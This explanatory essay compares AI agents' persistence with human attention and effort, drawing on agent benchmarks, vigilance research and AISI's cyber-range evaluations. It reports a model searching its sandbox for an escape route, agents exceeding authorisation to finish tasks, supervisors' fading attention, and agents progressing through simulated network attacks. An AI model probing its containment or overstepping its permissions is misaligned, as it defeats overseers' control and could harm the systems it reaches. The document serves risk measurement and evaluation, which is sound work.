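# Persistence in AI agents and in people: what it adds to risk in long tasks, and how it is measured

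## What persistence means for an agent and for a person

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which chooses the next action. Agents write software, search the web and run experiments, and some work on a single task for hours or days. A person doing the same work loses attention over time, may become discouraged after a few failures, and is paid throughout. If an agent does not tire, is it more dangerous on a long task than that person?

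OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that one of its models had searched for an hour for a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, where earlier models had given up. The company concluded that persistence gives a model more opportunities to take unwanted actions. It had also built this model to work alone for very long periods, and it credits the model with disproving a well-known conjecture in geometry. Developers want persistence even though it adds risk, and how much risk it adds depends on what exactly "persistence" means.

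### How an agent runs

The harness is the software around the model. It supplies the model's instructions and tools and determines when a run ends. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that testing an agent means testing the model and harness together. This matters for persistence because the same model can stop after ten minutes in one harness and work through the night in another. A run's trajectory is the full record of its actions, results and reasoning.

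Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token budget caps how many tokens a model may process or produce in one run. The context window is a separate limit on how much text the model can take into account at one time, often a few hundred thousand tokens. Long tasks easily exceed it. According to *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026), the model Qwen3-Coder-Next averages 8 million tokens and 154 turns per problem on one set of programming tasks. That is about 52,000 tokens a turn, so the total presumably counts much of the text many times, as the model rereads its history.

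Harnesses handle the overflow by compaction: when the window is nearly full, the model summarises the conversation so far and continues in a new window that begins with the summary. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the summary keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs and drops redundant tool output, and the agent continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* warns that a summary can lose a detail whose importance only becomes clear later. A restriction that the user mentioned only once, at the start, might be lost this way. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, though it did not trace this to compaction. Agents can also keep notes in files outside the window, or give part of the work to sub-agents that start with a clean window and return a short summary.

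### Four things that persistence runs together

*Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) defines persistence as the tendency to keep working until a task is complete. Here it has a similar meaning, the tendency to keep working after setbacks. When people say an agent "never gives up", they conflate this tendency with three other properties, but an agent can have any of the four without the others.

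One meaning of persistence is stamina, the ability to keep the quality of work steady as time on the task grows. A model doesn't tire as a person does, because its parameters normally stay the same throughout a run. But its work can still get worse, because it recalls the text in its context window less accurately as the window fills. Engineers call this context rot. Anthropic gives two reasons for it. First, the model relates every token to every other, so n tokens make n² pairs, and the relations get harder to capture as n grows. Second, the model's training data held more short sequences than long ones. The decline is gradual and is smaller in some models than in others.

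Context rot can look like discouragement, but shortening an agent's history can reduce it, a remedy that a discouraged person doesn't have. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran four models on difficult search questions. Long before the context window was full, the models gave up or offered wrong answers that they themselves marked as uncertain. Among runs of similar length, those with more failed steps in their history generally ended this way more often. Hard questions cause both failed steps and giving up, so the correlation alone proves little, but the researchers also tested an intervention. On one benchmark, the model GLM-4.7 ended 58.2% of its runs in one of these two ways. Summarising the history whenever it passed a set length cut that figure to 1.4% and raised accuracy from 33.8% to 49.0%. Many of the runs that no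 longer ended in these ways still never reached an answer; 41.6% ended without one.

A rival explanation for the decline in long runs is the number of steps. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine models on synthetic tasks such as keeping several account balances up to date, and found that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last. Shortening the context made the decline steeper. The two results can be reconciled, because an agent that tracks balances needs its history, while an agent that searches can mostly do without a record of its dead ends. Mittal's models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026, and they rarely recovered from a first mistake, so part of the fall comes from early errors carried forward. The size of the context window still affects newer models. In *EdgeBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 5.8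 points higher after two hours with a window of a million tokens than with 200,000, although it could use files and compaction in both cases. The lead was 4.4 points after twelve hours, so the disadvantage of the smaller window did not grow over time.

Persistence in the narrow sense is the choice to continue after failure, and it is largely a setting. Lee and colleagues switched it on by adding a line to the task that told the agent to see the work through, and by having the harness send a reminder, up to six times, whenever the agent tried to stop with the goal unmet. The agent could still stop and report back at any point. Training can also make an agent persist without reminders. A run's stopping rule is whatever ends the run, which may be the agent's own choice, a budget or a person.

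Agents often choose badly between continuing and stopping. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026), agents frequently continued with tasks that they could not complete because a necessary tool was missing, and used two to five times as many tokens as they would have by stopping early. GPT-5.5 was better than the open Qwen models at recognising such tasks. In the search experiments, agents stopped too soon, and a plain request to continue only reduced GLM-4.7's rate of giving up or guessing from 58.2% to 57.8%. An agent can be willing to continue without being able to do so usefully, which is why stamina needs its own name.

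Another attempt also costs different things for a person and an agent. A person spends paid hours that could have gone to other work, while an agent spends tokens. Tokens cost money too, especially at millions per problem, but where an attempt is cheap enough, it makes sense to try things with a very small chance of success. A sensible manager would not give an employee a week to pursue them. Repeated attempts also don't depend on the agent's disposition. A model that quits at the first obstacle is still persistent in effect if a script restarts it every time.

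Finally, an operator can run many copies of an agent at once. An employer who wants a hundred engineers has to find, hire and brief a hundred different people, while an operator with enough computing power and money can run the same model a hundred times. Together, the copies can finish in a day a search that would take one agent months. But they share the same blind spots, which limits how much the other ninety-nine add to the first.

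### Worker, attacker, supervisor

Calling an agent "more dangerous than a person" is ambiguous unless we specify which person. The obvious candidate is the worker who would otherwise do the task, such as an engineer who has to get a release out or an analyst who has to find a figure. This compares two ways of getting the same job done.

A person may also be the attacker, trying to break into a network by hand or directing an agent to try. The important comparison is how much further the attacker gets with the agent than without it, given the same money and skill.

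The supervisor reads the agent's requests for approval and its reports rather than doing the task himself, and is supposed to notice when something is wrong. An agent that works steadily for ten hours may be no more likely than a human worker to overstep at any given moment, but it may still be harder to supervise because the supervisor's attention fades while the agent keeps working.

An agent is more dangerous than a person if, given the same assignment and permissions, it is more likely to cause harm or causes greater harm. The permissions must match so that they don't account for the difference. An agent with the password to a production database may well be more dangerous than a new employee, but only because no company would give a new employee that password. The comparison also covers the whole assignment, including every attempt and every copy of the agent used on it. An agent could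 be more careful than a person at each step but more dangerous overall because it takes fifty times as many steps.

An agent can cause harm through misuse, in which a person directs it to a harmful end, or through an out-of-bounds action, in which it exceeds its authorisation in order to finish a legitimate task. In misuse, every attempt is part of the attack, so the victim is better off if the agent gives up early. With out-of-bounds actions, the early attempts are ordinary work, and the danger grows when the agent keeps going after permitted methods run out. Tests that leave persistence switched off may therefore miss some violations. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks in which the goal conflicts with a rule, is based on this premise.

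### The arithmetic of another attempt

Suppose each attempt at something succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent of one another. All n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose the chance p that a single attempt succeeds is 0.1%, and attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success is then 9.5% in 100 attempts and 95% in 3,000. At an hour each, 3,000 attempts would take a person about a year and a half of full-time work. A few hundred copies of an agent could make them in a day.

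AI developers call this quantity pass@k, the chance of at least one correct solution in k attempts. Anthropic compares it with the chance that all k attempts succeed, which falls as k grows. If attempts are independent, an agent that is right 75% of the time is right three times in a row only 42% of the time. The second quantity is the one that matters for following rules. An agent that has a 99.9% chance of staying within bounds at each step has, again assuming independence, a 5% chance of completing 3,000 steps without a violation.

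The assumption that repeated attempts are independent often fails for current agents. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents 280 chains of twenty programming requests, each request building on the last, and ran every chain eight times per model. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 66.7% of chains per attempt. If attempts were independent and all chains equally difficult, it would have completed practically all of them at least once in eight attempts, but it completed 83.9%. GPT-6 Astra completed 53.2% per attempt and 63.9% within eight. Chains differ in difficulty, and the models often fail on the same ones. On the first attempt, 16% of the chains were not completed by any of the ten models, whereas less than one chain would be expected by chance.

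The effect on the example above is large. Suppose nineteen targets in twenty can't be breached and each attempt on the twentieth has a 2% chance of success. The average chance per attempt is still 0.1%, but for a target picked at random, a hundred attempts now succeed 4.3% of the time and 3,000 attempts 5%, which is the limit however many more are made. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that, in general, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts on any single problem, but the average over a set with enough very hard problems falls only as a power law, which is much slower.

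*UpSkill* (2026) gives a rough correction for correlated attempts. If the outcomes of any two attempts have correlation ρ, then k attempts are equivalent to about k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.02, 3,000 attempts are equivalent to about 49 independent ones.

A failed attempt can also make the next one more likely to fail. Yang (2026) argues in *Why Retrying Fails* that this happens when an agent retries in the same context, where its failed work stays in view. His main evidence is that a coding agent solved 76.1% of problems at the first attempt and 81.2% within three, when independent attempts would have given 98.6%. Yang's model matches the observed 81.2% if a retry after failure succeeds only 11.3% of the time, but he chose that value to fit the result, so the match doesn't test the model. Differences in task difficulty could explain some or all of the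 gap. An agent that started afresh each time also fell short of the prediction for independent attempts, solving 33.2% at first and 49.5% within five attempts rather than 86.7%, and Yang attributes that shortfall to varying difficulty.

Dependence can help the agent as well. The agent can learn from an error message what not to try again, so its second attempt may be better than its first. When Cuadron and Gupta told their agents after each failed request that verification had failed, and allowed one repair, the average share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. Targets can also react to failed attempts. If a system locks an account after ten failed logins, n cannot exceed ten for that account.

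## How people's attention and effort decline

Calculations about repeated attempts don't account for changes in whoever makes them. By her three-hundredth attempt, an engineer may be tired or bored, or may have decided that the task is impossible. Psychologists study these changes in two separate bodies of research. One measures how long people can pay attention to a dull task, and the other measures how long they continue with a task they keep failing. The research on attention is older and has much stronger evidence.

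### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching their screens for German submarines. They missed more submarines the longer they watched, and the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. Mackworth devised a test, which Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, and published the results in 1948. A six-inch pointer moved around a blank white face, one step every second. Twelve times in 20 minutes, it skipped a step, and the participant had to report the skip. Some participants watched for two hours, some for one, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between.

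Detection fell by about 10% after the first half-hour and more slowly after that, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Later studies with many tasks found that the decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it occurring in the first 15. These are averages, and individual observers rarely decline so smoothly.

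People missed many signals even when fresh. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, reproduces results from three laboratories that showed observers about 30 signals an hour. The observers detected between 67% and 85% of the signals at the start and between just over 50% and 75% at the end.

The half-hour break restored performance completely. Mackworth also had some participants wait for a telephone message, which came after an hour and urged them to try harder. Waiting for it made them worse overall, but their detection rose sharply when it arrived. The call both interrupted the monotony and encouraged the listener, so it's unclear which helped. Others learned in advance that an aircraft on a second display would enter a danger zone after an hour and that they should then expect more signals. This did not improve their performance, which suggests that knowing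 when to be alert isn't enough.

### What makes the decline worse or better

In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, a 30-second interruption every five minutes also markedly reduced the decline. Feedback on performance has a similar effect. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* that rewards work only briefly. Lack of sleep makes the decline steeper.

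The events that an observer can ignore matter as much as the signals. When irrelevant events come faster, people detect fewer signals and their performance declines more, even if the proportion of signals stays the same. People also do worse when events are irregularly timed, because they can no longer rest between events. Studies of adding displays have had contradictory results. Jerison used three displays and saw a decline from the first signal. Adams and his colleagues used between six and 36 sources and found little or no decline over several hours, but their observers missed many signals throughout.

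On some tasks, performance does not decline. In one study of people checking mammograms for signs of cancer, sensitivity did not fall with time. Hemmerich and colleagues suggest that the high stakes may be the reason. Practice may be another reason, since Fisk and Schneider found that performance held steady once several hundred trials had made the detection automatic.

A missed signal also doesn't show whether the observer failed to see it or saw something and decided not to report it. Signal detection theory separates the two by counting false alarms as well as hits. If z converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal distribution, then

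d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

measures sensitivity, the ability to tell signals from everything else, and

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

measures how much evidence the observer demands before reporting. Suppose he begins with 84% hits and 16% false alarms, and an hour later has 69% and 7%. His d′ is 2 both times, but c has risen from 0 to 0.5. He can distinguish signals as well as before and has become more reluctant to report them.

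Researchers have argued since the 1960s about which of these changes causes the decrement. Swets concluded in 1977 that growing reluctance usually explained most of it. In 1995 See and colleagues analysed 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found a loss of sensitivity in the great majority. Thomson and colleagues objected in 2016 that false alarms in many modern experiments are so rare that they can hardly fall further. Growing reluctance then lowers only the hit rate, so calculated sensitivity falls even if real sensitivity hasn't. A 2022 reanalysis of one large dataset found that observers sometimes failed to respond, as they would if they had stopped paying attention.

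Observers may become reluctant to report signals partly because they learn how often signals occur. Craig's analysis of 30 studies suggested that observers start out overestimating the rate and report fewer signals as they discover the true one. This adjustment is sensible when a miss and a false alarm do about equal harm, but for a guard or a safety inspector, a miss usually does far more.

### Why attention fails

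The main explanation for the vigilance decrement is that watching for rare signals uses up attentional resources faster than people can replenish them, as Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) argue in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*. This fits the steeper decline on harder tasks and after poor sleep.

According to underload theories, monotonous tasks bore people and their minds wander. People do report more off-task thoughts as a watch goes on, and varied or engaging tasks sometimes improve their performance. However, *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* points out that early versions of this theory couldn't explain why people find vigilance tasks effortful and stressful. Grier (2003) cites a finding that absent-minded people performed as well as others on a standard vigilance task but rated it more demanding.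 They seem to have worked harder for the same result, which people doing the task mindlessly would not do.

Kurzban and colleagues (2013), in *An Opportunity Cost Model of Subjective Effort and Task Performance*, propose that the feeling of effort reflects the value of whatever else the mind could be doing, rather than the depletion of a resource. Daydreaming is always available and immediately pleasant, as *Feeling the force* explains, so a long task with a fixed reward seems less worthwhile the longer it lasts, and people put less effort into it. Westbrook, Kester and Braver (2013), in *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?*, showed that people will forgo money to avoid a harder mental task. This supports the idea that effort is a cost, but it is also consistent with depletion theories, since people would have reason to avoid using up a scarce resource.

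Paying people should help show whether their attention declines because a resource runs out or because they would rather do something more rewarding. If it is a preference, a large enough reward should keep their attention on the task. Rewards produce only a brief improvement, which neither theory explains well. An exhausted resource shouldn't recover when people are paid, and a preference for doing something else shouldn't return so soon. Hemmerich and colleagues discuss a proposal that combines the two theories, in which the brain holds an energy reserve that it uses only when the task seems worth it, but the evidence for this is still thin. Rest has so far worked better than bonuses, so employers can use it without knowing which theory is right.

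### Ego depletion

The idea of a depleted resource was also well known in research on self-control. According to the theory of ego depletion, all acts of self-control draw on one limited supply, so resisting a temptation leaves less for the next task. *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* links this theory to the energy, such as glucose, that effort consumes.

In the best-known experiment, Baumeister and colleagues (1998) sat hungry students in front of chocolates, biscuits and radishes and allowed some of the students to eat only the radishes. The students then tried to trace geometric figures without lifting the pencil or going over a line twice, which was impossible. Those who had resisted the chocolate gave up after about 8 minutes, compared with 19 minutes for those who had been free to eat it and 21 for a group that saw no food.

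Large replications have not found a general ego depletion effect, and if the effect exists in experiments of this kind, it is tiny. Hagger and colleagues (2016) tested ego depletion in 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants and measured an effect of 0.04 standard deviations. Vohs and colleagues (2021) used two other procedures in 36 laboratories with 3,531 participants and measured 0.06. Neither result was statistically distinguishable from zero. When Vohs and colleagues included participants whom their plan had excluded, the effect was 0.08 and statistically significant.

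These studies tested whether a short self-control task harms performance on the next task. Their results undermine the claim that a few minutes of restraint can drain a general store of willpower, and with it the easy explanation that someone gave up because their willpower ran out. They don't cast doubt on the vigilance decrement, which occurs within a single watch, or on the effects of lost sleep or a long working day. Nor do they refute Warm's theory, which concerns attention, although it too relies on a resource that researchers mostly infer from performance.

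### Giving up, and when it is right

Unsolvable puzzles are a standard way to measure persistence. The researcher records how long a person works, or how many attempts they make, before stopping. Since the puzzle has no solution, nobody stops early because they solved it. But this also means that stopping is the correct answer. For example, nobody can trace a figure in one stroke, without retracing a line, if more than two of its points join an odd number of lines. A student who knew this theorem could count the points, stop within a minute and get a very low score for persistence.

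Without the theorem, the solver has to learn from failure. Let q be the probability he gives at the start that the puzzle has a solution, and p the chance that one attempt succeeds if it has. After n failures, the probability that it has a solution is

q(1 − p)^n / [q(1 − p)^n + 1 − q].

If a person is initially 90% sure that a problem can be solved, and each attempt at a solvable problem has a 10% chance of success, he should be 52% sure after 20 failures and 12% sure after 40. The chance that his next attempt succeeds falls from 9% at the start to about 5% and then about 1%. He should stop once that chance, multiplied by the value of a solution, is less than the value of the time and effort another attempt would take. A person who persists for longer may be more determined, but he may also trust the experimenter more or have nothing better to do.

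Aspinwall and Richter (1999) found that optimists abandoned unsolvable problems sooner than other people when they had solvable ones to turn to. So giving up early does not necessarily mean that someone is discouraged. By contrast, the agents that lacked a tool they needed made the mistake of continuing to work.

### Fatigue in security work

People and agents already do similar work in computer security, which involves long periods of monitoring and repeated failure. In *Cyber Operations Stress Survey (COSS)* (2018), Dykstra and Paul surveyed 126 operators at the US National Security Agency who carry out tactical cyber operations, which use cyber tools to achieve a specific effect on a network. The operators completed 361 surveys, answering questions before and after each operation. Operations lasted 5.1 hours on average. Fatigue rose by 16% and frustration by 12%.

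Those percentages understate the change. In the slides for Paul and Dykstra's *Understanding Cognitive Stress in Tactical Cyber Operations*, average fatigue rose from 6.19 to 9.47 on a 20-point scale, so the 16% rise is measured against the whole scale. From the operators' starting levels, fatigue rose by about half and frustration by more than a third. Both began to compound after five hours.

It is less clear whether the operators did worse work. They rated their own success just as highly after long operations as after short ones. Only frustration was correlated with lower ratings, and the correlation was modest (−0.32). Paul told C4ISRNET, in *How long is too long for a cyber operation?* (2018), that frustration was the only thing really affecting how well people thought they were doing. But an operation that was going badly could instead have caused the frustration. No one compared the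 ratings with an objective measure of performance, so the survey shows that operators tire but doesn't measure how many mistakes they make as a result. Dykstra and Paul also note that longer operations carry a greater risk of detection, which would be true even if the operator never tired.

Experiments with professional attackers give a better view of their progress. *The Tularosa Study*, by Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, observed more than 130 red teamers, who attack networks with permission in order to test them, over two days. Some faced a network with decoy machines, and the researchers told some that there might be deception, whether or not there was. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) found that the attackers were hindered most when there were decoys and they had been warned of deception. Evidently,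 attackers can be slowed down by what they believe about a network as well as by what is on it. But the exercise had a set length, so it can't show how long a professional would continue against a real target before giving up.

Analysts in a security operations centre have too many software alerts to check, and their attention declines when most alerts turn out not to matter. This decline is called "alert fatigue". Suppose one alert in a hundred is a real attack, the same proportion as in Mackworth's clock test, and each alert takes ten minutes to check. An analyst would then check 48 alerts in an eight-hour day and find a real attack about once every two days, whereas Mackworth's observers had 36 signals an hour.

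There is less direct evidence on alert fatigue than the frequency of complaints about it suggests. The NSA reports that the growing volume of alerts has increased the demands on operators. In a 40-minute simulation cited by Dykstra and Paul, Sawyer and colleagues found that watching for cyber events resembled other vigilance tasks, such as air traffic control, and imposed a high mental workload. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21. The practitioners complained of very high rates of false alarms, but most of the alarms they called false had correctly detected activity that was legitimate. An analyst who dismisses such an alert may be making good use of his knowledge of the organisation, but a tired analyst's dismissals look the same in the records.

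### Shifts, breaks and handovers

Organisations have long known that people can't keep watch indefinitely, and they design work to allow for it. Noyes lists Mackworth's remedies as shorter working periods, breaks, feedback and, in the short term, amphetamines. Under European Union rules, airport screeners should normally spend no more than 20 minutes at a time reviewing X-ray images, which is about when most of the vigilance decrement has occurred. Paul and Dykstra advise managers to review their policies on breaks, scheduling and the length of operations.

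People can maintain continuous attention by taking turns, but this takes many staff. A week has 168 hours, so one seat that must never be empty needs 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness. If they alternate half an hour at the screen with half an hour away from it, and do no other useful work during the breaks, the seat needs 8.4 people. A US Air Force study that Dykstra and Paul cited also found that shift work and shift changes contributed to stress and burnout among cyber operators.

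Every change of shift also risks losing information. Starmer and colleagues (2014) introduced a structured procedure for patient handovers in nine hospitals, and medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. The study compared the hospitals before and after the change, without a control group, so other improvements may have contributed. An agent runs a similar risk when its context window fills and it continues from a summary.

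For a task that lasts days, it is often fairer to compare an agent with a team than with one person. A hospital or an intelligence service can already work around the clock, and an agent mainly makes that cheaper. A lone attacker or a small company can't staff three shifts, so an agent lets them keep working for longer than they otherwise could. In a team, though, the colleague who takes over hasn't spent hours on the current approach and may ask whether the job is worth continuing. When an agent resumes from its own summary, nobody new looks at the task unless the operator has arranged for it.

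## How long agents keep making progress, and where they fail

Mackworth compared how many signals his observers caught in each half-hour of a watch. Agent researchers instead plot success against tokens, because a run's clock time depends largely on computer speed. These curves now reach 100 million tokens for a single run, and for many recent models they are still rising at the largest budget tested. But long runs aren't always productive. The transcripts also show agents sending the same failed command again and again.

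### Drawing a budget curve

To draw a budget curve, a tester sets a high limit, lets the agent work, and notes how many tokens it had used when it first succeeded. One run then answers the question for every lower limit as well. If the agent succeeded after 12 million tokens, the run counts as a failure at 10 million and as a success at 20 million. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, define the curve for run i as

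S_i(t) = s_i if κ_i ≤ t, and 0 otherwise,

where t is the budget, s_i is the best score the run ever reaches, and κ_i is the number of tokens it had used when it first reached that score. The average of S_i(t) over all runs is the model's budget curve.

A curve made this way can never fall, because a run keeps its credit for a correct answer even if the agent later replaces it with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer, success rates dropped on most of their tests. The drop was largest on medical questions, where models found a good answer and then made it worse. The method also assumes that an agent would have worked the same way under a lower token limit, although an agent that knows its tokens are running out might hurry or guess.

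Budget curves usually have a logarithmic horizontal axis, where each step to the right multiplies the budget by ten. A straight line on such a plot means that progress continues, but each further gain of the same size takes a much larger increase in budget. If going from 1 million to 10 million tokens adds 15 percentage points, the next 15 points take another 90 million tokens.

### Two simulated attacks

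The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has drawn budget curves for long computer attacks. It builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, for agents to break into. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two ranges. In the first, called The Last Ones, the agent has to steal data from a protected database on a corporate network. The attack takes 32 steps, such as stealing passwords and moving from one machine to the next. The second range simulates an industrial control system, and the attack on it takes seven steps.

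Progress rose with the logarithm of the token budget, and AISI saw no plateau. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens brought gains of up to 59%, and the operator needed no particular technical skill to get them. At 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps on the corporate network, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. A 59% gain would take Opus 4.6 to about 15.6 steps, so ten times the tokens would add at most six steps, compared with the eight added by eighteen months of model development.

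The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about six hours for those steps and 14 hours for the whole attack, so the run covered less than half of the work, measured in expert time. On the industrial range, the newest models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps.

Newer models soon passed these results. In May 2026 AISI reported that a recent version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and the second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that no model completed The Last Ones with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. It also estimates that the attack would take an expert roughly 20 hours instead of 14, so the estimates of human time are rough.

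The finding of no plateau also has exceptions. McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, found that two of the five models they examined on The Last Ones levelled off before 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, seems to have reached the limit of what it could do. Mythos Preview levelled off because it had already completed most of the steps, so a flat curve alone doesn't show that an agent is stuck.

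### The price of a longer task

AISI also has results for a larger set of shorter tasks, in which the agent has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) describes tests it ran in parallel with Irregular, a company that evaluates AI systems for security. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. They tested models released before and during November 2025. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The newer models made good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget, and the older ones gained less. AISI cautions that it had enough runs to show that success rises with the budget, but too few to estimate success rates precisely.

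Late successes like these may occur simply because the tasks are longer. AISI's *More compute, more capability* plots the fewest tokens any agent used to solve each task against the time a skilled person would need. It covers 78 of AISI's own security tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI can complete. The security results came from 11 models released between April 2025 and April 2026, and the software results from 20 released between March 2023 and December 2025. The fewest tokens needed rose with human time as a power law with an exponent of 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs between 1.6 and 2 times as many tokens.

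AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one. These figures rise faster than the exponent allows, since it implies that an hour-long task should need at most sixty times as many tokens as a one-minute task, not a thousand times as many. The scatter around the trend is also wide, so neither the exponent nor the round figures can reliably predict how many tokens a particular task will need. Still, AISI looked only at the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task, so wasted effort alone can't explain the trend. The plot leaves out tasks that no agent has solved, some of which may need more tokens than anyone has yet used.

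If longer tasks need more tokens, a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first and makes a model look weaker than it is. AISI measured this effect using the 80% time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For one recent model, the horizon rose from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours at 50 million. For the best models of mid-2026, it rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. The best models gained more hours, but the proportional gains were similar, at about sixfold and sevenfold. The trend across all the leading models of the past year is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, which is better evidence that newer models use tokens well.

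McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improved mainly by solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently. The newer models used fewer tokens per success on only some kinds of work. AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test.

Long runs are still fairly cheap. At the limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and always less than $60. Irregular's runs cost from under $1 for easy tasks to nearly $100 for a few of the hardest. Cost per success matters more to an operator. This is the total spent on all runs, including failures, divided by the number of successes. It is high when the budget is too small for the agent to finish anything, falls as the budget grows, and then rises again as tokens go to runs in which the agent has already made a fatal mistake. The rise begins when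 another dollar buys fewer successes than the average dollar has bought so far. An operator who wants the most successes for the money should stop there, but one who needs a particular task done may have good reason to continue.

### Where the curve flattens

Computer security may suit persistent agents unusually well, so results from other fields matter. McFadyen and colleagues ran six models on five other benchmarks, with larger budgets than usual. The models were Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4, released between May 2025 and March 2026. The harness summarised the history once it passed 130,000 tokens. It let the agent submit up to 999 answers, but ended the run if three in a row were essentially the same.

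The study compares the score at the top of the usual budget range with the score at the study's own, higher limit. These limits ranged from less than twice the usual budget to hundreds of times that budget, so the last column of the table shows the gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Usual budget and study's limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
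|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Work at a computer's command line | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to existing software | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | Medical questions | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

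The gain on TerminalBench was small mostly because the budget increase was small, since all six models were still improving at the limit. On HealthBench, every model levelled off within the usual budget, and a limit more than 600 times higher made almost no difference. The averages for FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam combine very different results from different models, and FrontierMath had only twelve problems. AISI's headline gain for software, about 25%, is larger because it is measured from 1 million tokens, when many tasks were still unfinished.

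AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work. An agent that writes a program can run it, and an agent that attacks a server can see whether it got in. If the check fails, the agent can drop that approach, and if it passes, the agent can stop before it ruins a good solution. A model answering a medical question without tools can check its answer only with the same judgement that produced it.

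McFadyen and colleagues tested part of this explanation by running every task with and without feedback. With feedback, the model learned whether each answer was correct, or received a score on the medical questions. Without it, the harness only acknowledged each answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, the chance to submit more answers added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, it added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. Success did not differ significantly between the two conditions on the other three benchmarks. For TerminalBench and FrontierMath, this may be because the agents could already run code to check their work.

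The medical result is harder to explain. Missing feedback can't be the whole reason why HealthBench scores level off, because giving models a score after every answer did little to help. The researchers suggest that models may reach the limit of their medical knowledge, or that the grading model may be unable to recognise further improvement. The feedback on Humanity's Last Exam also came from an answer key, which a user with a new question wouldn't have.

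Many of these runs ended well before they used up their token budget. Without feedback, every HealthBench run ended because the model kept giving the same answer, as did at least 92% of runs on three of the other benchmarks. TerminalBench was the only benchmark where many runs (34%) used up their budget. Much of the flatness therefore comes from agents that had no new answers to give.

*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (February 2026) reported less optimistic results. It tested ten leading models and found that performance reached a plateau as single runs got longer, with several ways of extending them. However, it left out methods that compress the history, such as the compaction that AISI's agents relied on to get past their context windows. This may explain much of the disagreement.

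### Continue or start again

An operator with 50 million tokens can use them on one long run or on many short ones. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. The larger budget would also cover 25 attempts at 2 million tokens each. If every task had a 5% chance of success per attempt and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 72%, so the short runs would be the better choice. But if the 5% means that only one task in twenty is short enough to finish in 2 million tokens, repeated short runs will solve at most 5% of tasks.

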